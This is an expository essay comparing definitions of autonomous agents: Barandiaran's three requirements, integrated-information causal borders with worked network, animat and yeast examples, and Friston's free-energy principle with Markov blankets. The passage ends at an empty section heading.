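# Free energy, autopoiesis and semantic information as ways to define an autonomous agent without causal borders

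## What an account of autonomous agents has to explain

An autonomous agent is a system that is distinct from its surroundings, maintains itself and initiates its own actions. Organisms are the usual examples. Researchers in theoretical biology, philosophy and artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in computer models and synthetic systems) have tried to define the term precisely enough to apply it to any physical system, living or not. To do so, they have to specify which part of the world the agent is, and they disagree about this.

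A bacterium swimming towards food, a hurricane and a rock all persist for a while. The rock persists because its dynamics are so slow that it barely changes in a year. A hurricane lasts only as long as energy flows through it from a warm ocean to a cold atmosphere. The bacterium also depends on a flow of energy, but it helps maintain that flow by sensing the direction in which a nutrient becomes more concentrated and swimming that way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, reserve the term "autonomous agent" for systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium that actively maintain their own existence. They distinguish these from "passive" structures that appear whenever the outside conditions are right, such as Bénard cells, the regular circulation patterns in a layer of fluid heated from below.

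The laws of physics do not specify where a bacterium ends and its surroundings begin. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that the same laws hold in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that does not. Agents are also open systems, which exchange matter and energy with their surroundings, so the equations of motion link the two wherever one draws the boundary. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, observes that people who study a subsystem usually take its boundary for granted. Even the cell membrane, which seems the obvious boundary, does not cleanly separate a bacterium from its surroundings, because the flagella extend through it and sugar molecules from outside become part of the cell's chemistry.

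### Individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity

To call the bacterium an agent is to claim that it is an individual, that its swimming is its own doing, and that reaching the food is good for it. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) turn each of these claims into a requirement, and the three requirements are convenient for assessing the accounts that follow.

*Individuality* is the requirement that a system distinguish itself from its environment, without needing an observer to do so. A table, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Gravity holds a planetary system together, but astronomers still decide by convention what counts as part of it. If every agent needed an observer to define it, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and his co-authors conclude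 that at least some systems must distinguish themselves from their environment, and they take organisms to do so by continually regenerating their own parts and boundary.

*Interactional asymmetry* is the requirement that the system be a source of activity. It is harder to pin down than it sounds. One could say that an action is whatever the system powers with its own energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and still flies where it wants. One could look instead for statistical signs that changes in the system precede changes outside it. A person diving off a cliff and a person falling off one are then almost indistinguishable, apart from a split second at the top. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation. They write the interaction as

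$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetric between agent and environment. The third is not, because the agent changes $p$, a subset of $Q$, during some interval $T$. For example, the diver's leg muscles change the conditions from solid ground to free fall, and gravity then drives the motion.

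*Normativity* is the requirement that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. Parkinson's tremors start in the person's own body, but nobody counts them as actions, because they serve none of the person's goals. A planet's motion doesn't meet the requirement either, because a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravitation. A bacterium can fail to find food, and it dies if it keeps failing, so the standard comes from what it needs to stay alive.

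Barandiaran and his co-authors try the requirements out on five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
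| Bacterium swimming up a nutrient gradient | yes | yes | yes | yes |

No case fails on individuality alone, and on their view none could, because an action or a norm has to belong to an individual. The results in the asymmetry column are less secure. The tremor and the bacterium pass because the body is "the energetic and dynamic source" of the movement, but the gliding bird had already cast doubt on a similar criterion. By their own account, their treatment of modulation is incomplete.

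The full definition describes an organisation that would meet all three requirements. The system is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and any process would run down if cut off from the rest. The environment consists of the outside processes that affect the network and are affected by it. The system must depend on conditions in that environment, and it must alter its coupling to the environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes. The definition does not refer to chemistry, so patterns of neural activity or social habits could qualify as well as cells.

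The rock fails because it has no such network. The hurricane is harder to rule out. Its winds speed up evaporation from the sea, the vapour condenses and releases heat, and the heat drives the winds, which looks much like processes enabling one another. It seems to fail only on the last clause, because it drifts where the surrounding air carries it and does nothing to stay over warm water. *A Matter of Time* (2026) places the difference earlier, in what each system builds. An organism regenerates the constraints, such as membranes, that channel its flows of matter and energy, whereas an ordinary dissipative structure (a pattern that exists by using up an energy flow) does not. Either way, someone has to list the processes before looking for a network among them, and has to judge how much self-maintenance is enough.

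Later formal work has tended to address the requirements one at a time. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) models how an action can start inside a system, and treats the boundary between system and environment as a prerequisite. *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (2026) still lists the boundary as a central challenge. It proposes defining the boundary by closed loops of causal and constitutive relations (the latter are, roughly, relations between a thing and what makes it up), but does not address self-maintenance.

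### A definition in two parts, and three alternatives to one of them

Albantakis wants to calculate an agent's boundary. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) credits the 2018 published version of her essay with defining an agent as "an open physical system with stable, self-defined and self-maintained causal borders" that has "the capacity to perform actions that causally originate within the system itself". A causal border is the limit of a set of elements whose constraints on one another form a maximum of integrated information. Integrated information measures how much cause-effect power over itself a system loses when it is cut at its weakest point. In her slides *A quantitative account of agents and their actions*, Albantakis weakens the second condition, requiring only that actions be "(partially)" caused from within. The change is sensible,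 because the actions of anything that responds to its senses will have some outside causes.

In Albantakis's definition, the borders correspond to individuality, and the requirement that actions originate within the agent corresponds to interactional asymmetry. She deliberately includes no separate requirement for normativity, and "self-maintained" comes closest to one. Her essay concerns small simulated creatures that evolve to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. She argues that an observer may describe this as the creature's goal without its being a goal for the creature, since the experimenter wrote the rule that selects for it. She leaves open what a system would need to have goals of its own.

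Juel and colleagues mention three other approaches in a parenthesis about finding systems that satisfy the first part of the definition, the one about borders. For the definition as a whole, they refer to a different, information-based proposal by Daniel Polani and co-workers. So they present the three approaches as other ways to find the individual, and don't claim that any of them explains where an action originates.

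The neuroscientist Karl Friston defines the system as what lies inside a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he argues that anything with such a blanket and stable long-run statistics will appear to act to preserve itself. In a 2015 study of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, Randall Beer looks for processes that form a closed network. According to Biehl's summary, Beer derives a pattern's boundary from that closure. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing, and suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of this information.

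That last proposal fits Juel's parenthetical remark least well, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert begin with a world already divided into system and environment. Only later do they suggest that one might search for the division that gives the most semantic information. Their proposal is more useful for explaining normativity than borders, since a system that needs information to survive has something at stake.

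### States, information and interventions

These accounts draw on a small stock of mathematics, and simple cases with two possibilities are enough to introduce it.

A *state* is the value of every variable in a system at one moment. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. Suppose a molecule is either folded or unfolded, and each second it switches with probability 0.1. If it starts out folded, the probability that it is folded is 0.9 after one second and 0.82 after two, and it approaches 0.5. At 0.5 the probabilities no longer change, although the molecule goes on switching. Physicists call this distribution a *steady state*.

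*Shannon entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$S(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The molecule's entropy is 0 bits at the start, 0.47 after one second, 0.68 after two, and 1 bit in the end. Each state also has a surprisal, $-\log_2 p(x)$, and entropy is the average surprisal. After one second, "folded" has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and "unfolded", the improbable state, has 3.32. Entropy is a property of a distribution, not of a single object, which is why Kolchinsky and Wolpert speak of a distribution over rocks when they ask how well a rock keeps itself in a low-entropy state.

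*Mutual information* measures how much the state of one thing gives away about the state of another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If food is equally likely to lie to the left or right of a bacterium, and the bacterium always heads towards it, the mutual information between the bacterium's heading and the food's location is 1 bit. This falls to 0.53 bits if the bacterium chooses the right direction nine times in ten, and to zero if it chooses at random. Mutual information is symmetric, so the food's location carries exactly as much information about the bacterium's heading as the heading does about the location. Mutual information by itself therefore cannot show whether the bacterium or the food is the agent.

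Two things can share information only by way of a third. Let the sugar outside a cell be high or low with equal probability. A receptor on the surface matches the sugar level nine times in ten, and a signal inside the cell matches the receptor nine times in ten. The signal then matches the sugar 82 per cent of the time ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$), which amounts to 0.32 bits. But anyone who already knows that the receptor is active expects the signal to be on with probability 0.9, whatever the sugar level. Given the receptor, signal and sugar are *conditionally independent*:

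$$p(\text{signal},\text{sugar}\mid\text{receptor}) = p(\text{signal}\mid\text{receptor})\;p(\text{sugar}\mid\text{receptor})$$

In this toy cell, the receptor acts as a Markov blanket. If sugar leaked through the membrane and affected the signal directly, the equation would no longer hold.

Knowing a third thing can also create a dependence. If two switches are unconnected, the position of one can't be inferred from the position of the other. But if a lamp lights only when both are in the same position, anyone who sees the lamp lit can infer one switch's position from the other's. For this reason, a set's Markov blanket must include any other influences on the states that the set influences, in addition to those states and the states that influence the set.

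Suppose instead that the receptor drives both a pigment and a motor inside the cell, each of which matches it nine times in ten. Pigment and motor then agree 82 per cent of the time, share 0.32 bits of information, and are conditionally independent given the receptor. The table of probabilities is identical to the one for sugar, receptor and signal, so observation alone cannot distinguish the two arrangements, but an *intervention* can. If the sugar is set to high by hand, the signal comes on with probability 0.82. If pigment is added by hand, the probability that the motor runs stays at 0.5, because the pigment has no effect on the motor.

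Albantakis relies on interventions for this reason. She considers a system placed in each of its possible states with equal probability and works out what follows from each, because the states a network visits when left alone contain correlations that can hide or exaggerate its parts' effects on one another. Kolchinsky and Wolpert intervene on the link between system and environment. Their most drastic intervention, which they call scrambling, replaces the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ with the product $p(x)\,p(y)$. The bacteria still head left and right as often as before, and the food still lies left and right as often, but the bacteria's direction is no longer correlated with the food's location. Kolchinsky and Wolpert then let the dynamics run and compare how well the system survives with and without the intervention.

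Friston defines the blanket as separating two sets of states "in a statistical sense", and also describes it in terms of which states influence which. These descriptions are not equivalent in the toy cell. Statistically, the receptor separates sugar from signal as well as it separates pigment from motor, but an influence passes through it only between sugar and signal.

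## Causal borders: finding the agent by integrated information

Albantakis's method for calculating causal borders comes from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) equates an experience with the causal structure of a set of elements that, as a whole, constrains itself more than any overlapping set does. One can reject that claim about experience and still use the calculation to find borders.

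The analyst has to supply a model, and the rest is calculated from it. The model lists the elements, the states each can take, and the probability of every next state given every present state. Those probabilities should come from interventions or from knowing the rule that governs each element.

### A border in a four-node network

A hypothetical creature has a sensor $S$, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$, and a motor $M$, each either on or off. The environment sets $S$. At every step, $B$ copies the last state of $A$, and $M$ copies the last state of $B$. When $S$ is off, $A$ copies the last state of $B$ with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite state with probability 0.1. When $S$ is on, $A$ turns on regardless of $B$'s last state. Currently, $S$ is off and the other three are on.

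The rules below come from IIT 4.0, which Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) set out in *System Integrated Information*. To score the set $\{A,B\}$, we hold everything outside it fixed in its present state, so $S$ stays off. We then set $A$ and $B$ to each of their four combinations of states.

| $A$, $B$ set to | Probability that $A$ is on next | Probability that $B$ is on next |
|---|---|---|
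| off, off | 0.1 | 0 |
| off, on | 0.9 | 0 |
| on, off | 0.1 | 1 |
| on, on | 0.9 | 1 |

From the present state (on, on), the next state is again (on, on) with probability 0.9. The average probability of this outcome over all four rows, weighted equally, is only 0.25, so the set's present state strongly favours it.

Now cut the set by replacing the signal from $B$ to $A$ with a coin toss. $A$ then comes on with probability 0.5, $B$ still comes on for certain, and the probability of (on, on) falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The integrated effect information across this cut is

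$$\varphi_e = p\,\log_2\frac{p}{p^{\text{cut}}} = 0.9\,\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.76 \text{ bits}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the favoured next state in the intact network and $p^{\text{cut}}$ its probability after the cut. The factor in front of the logarithm lowers the score when the effect is spread over several possible states. A second calculation of the same form looks backwards, at how firmly the present state points to a particular previous one. The lower of the two results counts, because the theory requires a system to be affected by itself as well as to affect itself. Here both are 0.76.

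Cutting the link from $A$ to $B$ instead loses 0.90 bits, and cutting both links loses 1.66. Bigger cuts tend to lose more, so the rule for finding the weakest point divides each loss by the number of connections that the cut could sever. This gives 0.76 for the link from $B$ to $A$, 0.90 for the link from $A$ to $B$, and 0.83 for both. The weakest point is the noisy link from $B$ to $A$, and the integrated information of $\{A,B\}$ is the loss there before division, 0.76 bits.

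The network has 14 other candidate sets, and all of them score zero. Single nodes score zero because no node influences itself. Any larger set other than $\{A,B\}$ contains the sensor, which receives nothing from the others, or the motor, which sends nothing back, so at least one cut makes no difference. The causal border therefore runs around $A$ and $B$ and leaves the sensor and motor in the environment.

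If the sensor turns on, $A$ will turn on regardless of what $B$ does. Cutting the link from $B$ then makes no difference, so $\{A,B\}$ also scores zero. The wiring hasn't changed, but the creature has no causal border until the sensor turns off again.

### What changed between versions 3.0 and 4.0

The studies of animats, yeast and navigation below all used version 3.0 of the theory, from 2014, which requires a longer calculation. For every subset of a candidate set, it finds the nodes whose past and future states that subset constrains most irreducibly. It collects these constraints into a "cause-effect structure", cuts the system, and measures how much the structure changes. The change, written $\Phi$, is calculated with the earth mover's distance, which depends on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Version 4.0 uses a different measure,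 and it finds the border by the direct calculation above before working out the structure inside it.

The longer route has a serious fault, which is that it can give several values of $\Phi$ for the same system. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, trace this to ties. Their simplest case is an AND gate and an OR gate that feed each other, both off. The AND gate's state constrains its own past, the OR gate's past and the past of the pair equally well. Version 3.0 of the theory requires choosing one of the three but has no generally valid rule for doing so. For the AND gate alone, one selection of cause and effect gives a value of 5/36 and another gives 5/72. For the full two-gate system, Hanson and Walker find 83 admissible values of $\Phi$, including zero.

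The system-level value in version 4.0 does not depend on those choices, so this fault should not affect it. Ties can still occur, and if two overlapping sets share the highest score, neither counts as a unit. The measure is also still changing, so a value of integrated information means little unless one knows which version produced it. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), for example, adds "intrinsic differentiation" to the quantities whose minimum determines a system's score.

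### Evolved animats and a yeast cell cycle

Albantakis started with 50 populations of simulated creatures, or "animats", whose brains had up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, initially unconnected. Over 60,000 generations she selected them for catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Thirteen populations produced animats with perfect scores, and in six of those the wiring contained loops.

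Her essay compares an animat with loops to one without. In the animat with loops, two hidden elements feed back to each other and form a causal border. In the other, signals run only forwards from sensors to motors, and $\Phi$ is zero for any choice of elements. The two animats are equally fit, so the loop gave no advantage in this task. When the task required more memory (catching sizes 3 and 6 and avoiding 4 and 5), the animats evolved more integrated brains with higher $\Phi$.

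The border here encloses only two of the creature's elements. As in the four-node network, the sensors and motors fall outside it, and so would any sense organ that receives no signals back from the brain. This is an odd result for a theory of agents, since most people would say that an animal's eyes are part of the animal.

In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017), Marshall, Kim and colleagues looked for causal borders in a model of nine proteins that regulate cell division in fission yeast. Each protein is either present or absent, and the proteins activate or inhibit one another. From the right starting state, the model steps through a sequence of nine states that matches the phases of division and ends in a resting state. One protein, SK, only sends signals, so it cannot belong to an integrated set. With the model in its resting state, they calculated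 $\Phi$ for the possible subsets of the other eight proteins and found three local maxima, which are sets with higher $\Phi$ than the slightly larger and slightly smaller sets around them.

| Set of proteins | $\Phi$ (version 3.0) |
|---|---|
| All eight | 0.431 |
| Cdc2/13, Ste9, Rum1 | 0.090 |
| Cdc2/13, Ste9, Rum1, Cdc2/13*, Wee1, Cdc25 | 0.001 |

The set of eight is also a local maximum in every other state of the sequence for which $\Phi$ is defined. It is undefined in one state, which the eight proteins cannot reach by themselves while SK is held fixed. The researchers then analysed the "backbone" of the network, the smallest set of connections that still produces the whole sequence. The backbone as a whole has a $\Phi$ of zero. Its largest integrated part has six nodes and is a local maximum in only three of the eight states. So in the yeast model, as in the animats, a network can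 do the same job with or without a causal border.

Marshall and colleagues conclude that the full network has "self-defined and self-maintained borders". Their calculation supports "self-defined" better than "self-maintained". Proteins in the model switch on and off, but no node or connection can decay, so the network has nothing to repair. They have shown that the border stays in place while the cell divides, though not in every state. When only SK is active, the sole maximum contains six proteins instead of eight. They point out that the model covers a small part of a cell and has no membrane. A fuller model might even place the membrane outside the border, as a helpful background condition.

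A different method also picks out the proteins in the three-protein set. Holding any one of them at its resting value increases the number of starting states from which the network settles into the correct state. The researchers predict that knocking out all three genes in real yeast would have a greater effect than the separate knockouts added together, which a laboratory could test. The $\Phi$ value is much less secure. Hanson and Walker found 244 admissible values for this set, from 0 to 0.83, and Walker also co-wrote the original study. The eight-protein set was too large for them to check, though they expect the same problem there. Someone would have to recalculate the yeast results under version 4.0 before relying on them.

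### Tracing an action to its causes

A border does not settle where an action originates, which is the second half of Albantakis's definition. For this Juel and colleagues used a companion method called actual causation. It takes a particular event and asks which part of the preceding state brought it about. For the state of a single node, the strength of a candidate cause is

$$\alpha = \log_2\frac{p(\text{cause}\mid\text{event})}{p(\text{cause})}$$

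and the actual cause is the candidate with the highest $\alpha$. When the event is the joint state of several nodes, the method counts only the information that the nodes do not already provide separately.

Suppose the made-up creature's motor has just come on. $B$ must have been on one step earlier, which raises the probability that $B$ was on from 0.5 to 1, so $\alpha$ is 1 bit. $B$ was on because $A$ had been on, also with an $\alpha$ of 1 bit. $A$ could have been turned on by $B$ or by the sensor. If the sensor was off, the cause is $B$, with 0.34 bits, because $A$'s being on makes it more probable that $B$ had been on and less probable that the sensor had been off. If the sensor was on, the cause is the sensor, whose 0.42 bits exceed $B$'s value, and the chain ends outside the creature. The same movement can therefore have an internal cause on one occasion and an external cause on another.

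Juel and his co-authors evolved 50 populations of animats for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Block sizes to catch | Block sizes to avoid | Sensors | Populations reaching 80% fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 3 | 2 | 49 |
| One sensor | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Hard task | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 48 |

The analysis traced each action back to its direct causes among the sensors and hidden nodes, then to their causes, and so on until only sensors remained or it had gone back 15 steps. In both harder conditions, the chains were stronger in total and lasted longer inside the animat than in the baseline. The share of causal strength that came from hidden nodes rose only in the one-sensor condition, where an animat must make up for the missing sensor by remembering what it has already detected. The one-sensor results come mainly from the 11 populations that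 learned the task. In the hard task, sensors and hidden nodes both contributed more, so the balance between them stayed about the same.

An animat's memory of a block came in through its sensors, so a long chain of internal causes may only carry forward an earlier input. The researchers leave open whether the cause of a cause is also a cause of the action. They also took the animat's nodes as given rather than calculating a border.

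Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, measured both halves of the definition on the same agents. The agents evolved to follow a path marked with symbols for left and right turns, again in 50 separate runs for each of three conditions. In the easiest condition, the symbols always had the same meaning. In the other two, the meanings changed from trial to trial, and an agent did best if it worked them out and remembered them. The final agent completed every path in 97 of the 150 runs, and Albantakis compared these 97 agents on many proposed measures of autonomy.

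The share of an agent's movements that came from its hidden nodes did not correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy, including $\Phi$. One agent with a $\Phi$ of zero had a high share. So an action can be "caused from within" in an agent that has no causal border. For such an agent, "within" can only mean among the nodes the experimenter listed. The second half of the definition, that actions are caused from within, therefore depends for its meaning on the first half, that the agent has a causal border.

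The study also shows that intervening on an agent can give different results from observing it. One measure estimates how much of an agent's state its last four sensor readings leave unexplained. Calculated from observed behaviour, it was about 0 bits in the easy condition and 1 bit in the other two, almost regardless of the agent's wiring, so it mostly reflected what the task demanded. An interventional version varied widely between agents in the same condition because it reflected how each agent was built.

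### Too many sets, and too many scales

A system of four nodes has 15 candidate sets, one of eight has 255, and one of 43 has nearly nine trillion. Each set also has its own partitions to search, and according to *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026), the search for the weakest one in version 4.0 grows as the factorial of the number of elements. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) describes the versions after 2008 as applicable only to small discrete systems. One shortcut is to rule out every set in which some element cannot reach another along the connections, since such a set cannot score above zero. This removes many candidates at once, but the search is still infeasible for a whole bacterium.

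In *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018), Miguel Aguilera and Ezequiel Di Paolo studied networks so large and uniform that statistical averages can replace the enumeration, though they had to revise some of the theory's assumptions. In their models, integrated information grows without limit at certain critical points. By comparing how it grows in different blocks of a network, they could separate an integrated unit from its environment. This is encouraging for the general idea of a causal border, but it supports a modified measure, not the one used for the animat and yeast results.

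Another difficulty is that the border can depend on which elements are chosen. A neuron consists of molecules, and a border drawn around neurons may not match one drawn around molecules. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) defend the theory by arguing that integrated information can be higher at a large scale than at a small one, and that this explains why agents are macroscopic.

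One example is an animat made of 72 logic gates. All the gates except the two sensors are grouped into five "black boxes". The analysis treats each box as a single node and reads only its output, once every four steps. Three of these boxes, which contain 43 gates in total, make up the animat's integrated core. At the level of gates, the core has a $\Phi$ of 0.032, because the weakest cut disturbs only two gates. At the level of boxes, the same cut also changes how the boxes constrain one another, and $\Phi$ is higher.

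The researchers find a similar difference for actions. To move left, the animat turns one motor on and leaves the other off. At the level of gates, each motor's state has a cause but the combination has none of its own, whereas at the level of boxes the combination has its own cause, with a strength of 0.35 bits. They conclude that someone with a full list of microscopic events could predict the movement without being able to explain why the animat moved left.

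This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only the smallest parts of a system can be causes. It is weaker evidence that the method can find an agent, because Albantakis and colleagues built the gates to imitate a network they already had and so knew which grouping to try. They acknowledge that a smaller set of gates or an intermediate grouping might score higher. In another constructed network, *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* reports peaks of 0.453, 0.080 and 2.333 at three scales, while the vast majority of groupings score zero. The theory's rule of taking the highest value gives one answer in principle, but the analyst has to search all the groupings as well as all the subsets to find it.

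### Background conditions and feedforward controllers

The method deliberately holds the surroundings fixed to separate what a system does to itself from what the world does to it. As a result, the border can depend on the state of the world. The made-up creature loses its border whenever its sensor comes on, and the yeast network loses two of its eight proteins when only SK is active. Albantakis's definition requires *stable* borders, so a real agent would need enough internal connections that no ordinary input could override them all. Whether organisms meet that condition has to be determined empirically and can't be settled with models of eight or nine nodes.

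The theory's most controversial consequence is that a controller without loops is not an agent, even if it behaves exactly like an integrated agent. Albantakis accepts that a feedforward network with enough elements and time steps could in principle perform any task, but she holds that autonomy depends on how a system does something as well as on what it does. In *Causal Composition*, Albantakis and Tononi (2019) support this with small systems that all cycle through every one of their possible states, and so look equivalent from outside, yet differ in how their parts constrain one another. These examples show that there is a real difference between such systems, but not that autonomy consists in that difference.

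She also argues that evolution should favour integrated networks when resources are scarce and the environment is complicated, because they need fewer elements and connections than feedforward networks that do the same job. If so, most evolved agents will be integrated, but that is no reason to exclude a less efficient feedforward controller that somebody builds as an agent.

Albantakis's best argument is that a theory that counts agents needs a test of unity, because two separate modules can score as well as one unified system on measures of informational closure or dynamical complexity. Integrated information provides such a test. A critic could agree that a test is needed but prefer a weaker one, such as whether the wiring contains a loop. By that test, the made-up creature remains the same unit whether its sensor is on or off, but by Albantakis's it stops being a unit whenever the sensor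 turns on.

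## The free-energy principle: the agent as what lies behind a Markov blanket

Friston also looks for a set of variables shielded from the rest of the world, but he defines the shield, called a Markov blanket, by the system's long-run statistics. It therefore doesn't vanish when a sensor switches on, as Albantakis's causal border can. Friston counts both the blanket and what it encloses as part of the system, so a creature's sensors and motors belong to the creature.

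Advocates of the free-energy principle used to argue that living things must minimise a quantity called free energy because they would otherwise disperse and cease to exist. In *Life as we know it*, Friston admitted that this was "somewhat tautological" and reversed the argument. He argued that anything that persists behind a Markov blanket will appear to minimise free energy, and so will appear to draw inferences about its surroundings and act on them. *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) extended the argument to every distinguishable thing, from electrons to people.

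In both versions, the analyst has to start by supplying a list of variables and a law of motion. In 2019 Friston added that each variable can summarise the blanket of some smaller thing, whose own variables summarise still smaller blankets, and so on down. He therefore doesn't have to name a bottom level, but an analyst still has to choose a level at which to start.

### Motion on a surprisal landscape

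Let $x$ stand for all the variables of the world under study, system and surroundings together. They change according to

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of $x$, the flow $f(x)$ is the average direction and speed of change in state $x$, and $\omega$ is random noise with a strength of $\Gamma$. For a grain of pollen on a spring in water, $f$ would be the pull of the spring and $\omega$ the kicks from water molecules.

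Noise makes any single run unpredictable, but the probability density $p$ over states changes in a lawful way, which physicists describe with the Fokker–Planck equation:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot\left(f\,p - \Gamma\,\nabla p\right)$$

Here $\nabla$ stands for the slope in every direction, and $\nabla\cdot$ for the net outflow from a point. The flow carries probability with it, and noise spreads probability from regions of high density to regions of low density. Friston assumes that these two effects eventually balance and leave a steady-state density $p(x)$. In 2013 he limited the argument to processes lasting seconds to hours, so a cell's "steady state" has to mean its usual condition while it is alive.

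Friston writes surprisal as $\Im(x) = -\ln p(x)$, with natural logarithms, which give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). One can picture surprisal as a landscape in which common states lie in the valleys and rare states on the peaks. The result on which most of the 2019 monograph rests is that the flow then takes the form

$$f(x) = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla\Im(x)$$

The term $-\Gamma\nabla\Im$ is the *dissipative* part of the flow, which runs straight downhill. The term $Q\nabla\Im$ is the *circulating* part, which runs along the contours because $Q$ is antisymmetric (swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign).

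Substitution confirms that this flow keeps the density steady. Since $\nabla\Im = -\nabla p/p$, the bracket in the Fokker–Planck equation reduces to $-Q\nabla p$. If $Q$ is constant, the terms in the net outflow of $-Q\nabla p$ cancel in pairs, so $p$ does not change over time. The dissipative part offsets the spreading caused by noise, and the circulating part moves probability around without accumulating it anywhere.

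Take two variables, $x$ and $y$, with surprisal $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$ plus a constant, and let $\Gamma = 1$. The flow is

$$\dot{x} = -x + ky, \qquad \dot{y} = -y - kx$$

plus noise. If $k$ is zero, the state heads straight for the origin. If $k$ is 5, it spirals in, and Friston compares such a path to a winding one down a mountain. Either way, the steady-state density is the same round bell curve.

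Surprisal here describes a system's motion and doesn't cause it. The analyst works out the surprisal of each state from how the system moves, so "flowing towards low surprisal" means that the system tends to return to the states it usually occupies.

### Dividing the world in four

Next Friston sorts the variables into four groups according to what acts on them. His biological example is a cell.

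| Group | Symbol | What acts on it directly | In a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| External states | $\eta$ | external, sensory and active states | surrounding medium |
| Sensory states | $s$ | external, sensory and active states | cell membrane |
| Active states | $a$ | sensory, active and internal states | actin filaments beneath the membrane |
| Internal states | $\mu$ | sensory, active and internal states | interior of the cell |

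Sensory and active states together make up the blanket, $b = (s,a)$. External states can influence internal ones only through sensory states, and internal states can influence external ones only through active states. Friston expects such arrangements almost everywhere, because most forces weaken with distance. If two groups are too far apart to affect each other directly, whatever lies between them forms a blanket. The pattern of influences must also last longer than the fluctuations of the states. Friston writes that a cell's surface meets this condition but a candle flame does not, because the gas streaming off the flame destroys any arrangement of molecules almost at once.

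Friston's argument also needs internal and external states to be conditionally independent given the blanket, as signal and sugar were given the receptor in the toy cell. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, prove that neither this independence nor the pattern of influences in the table implies the other, so the argument has to assume both. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) points out that the steady-state density can even have a blanket while internal and external states act on each other directly.

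With the division in place, there is an apparent puzzle. External states do not act on internal ones, yet internal states flow down a landscape whose shape depends on external states. Friston resolves it by averaging. For given blanket and internal states, he averages both sides of the flow equation over the external states that tend to accompany them. The left side doesn't change, because the internal flow never depended on external states. On the right, the full surprisal gives way to $\Im(b,\mu)$, the surprisal of the system's own states:

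$$f_\mu = (Q_{\mu\mu} - \Gamma_{\mu\mu})\,\nabla_\mu\Im(b,\mu), \qquad f_a = (Q_{aa} - \Gamma_{aa})\,\nabla_a\Im(b,\mu)$$

The subscripts mark the parts of $f$, $Q$, $\Gamma$ and the slope that belong to internal or active states. (Omitting circulation between groups, as this short form does, requires further assumptions.) Internal and active states thus both tend towards the conditions in which the system is usually found.

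### An example with three variables

An invented world with one external, one blanket and one internal variable is small enough to work out completely. Suppose the steady-state density is a bell curve centred on zero, with the precision matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

whose rows and columns stand for $\eta$, $b$ and $\mu$ in that order. A precision matrix is the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances. For bell curves, a zero in it means that two variables are independent once the others are known, so the zeros in the corners make $b$ a Markov blanket.

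The surprisal is $\eta^2 + b^2 + \mu^2 - \eta b - b\mu$ plus a constant. With $\Gamma = 1$ and no circulation, the flow is

$$\dot{\eta} = b - 2\eta, \qquad \dot{b} = \eta + \mu - 2b, \qquad \dot{\mu} = b - 2\mu$$

plus noise in each case. The external and internal variables don't appear in each other's equations. The blanket variable responds to both and acts on both, so it does the work of a sensory and an active state at once.

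Inverting the matrix gives the variances and covariances:

$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1\\ 2 & 4 & 2\\ 1 & 2 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

The external and internal variables have a covariance of 1/4 and a correlation of 1/3, so each gives some information about the other. Given the blanket variable $b$, they are independent, each with mean $b/2$ and variance 1/2. When $b$ is 2, for instance, both means are 1. Either mean therefore determines the other, although the two variables never interact.

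### Internal states as beliefs

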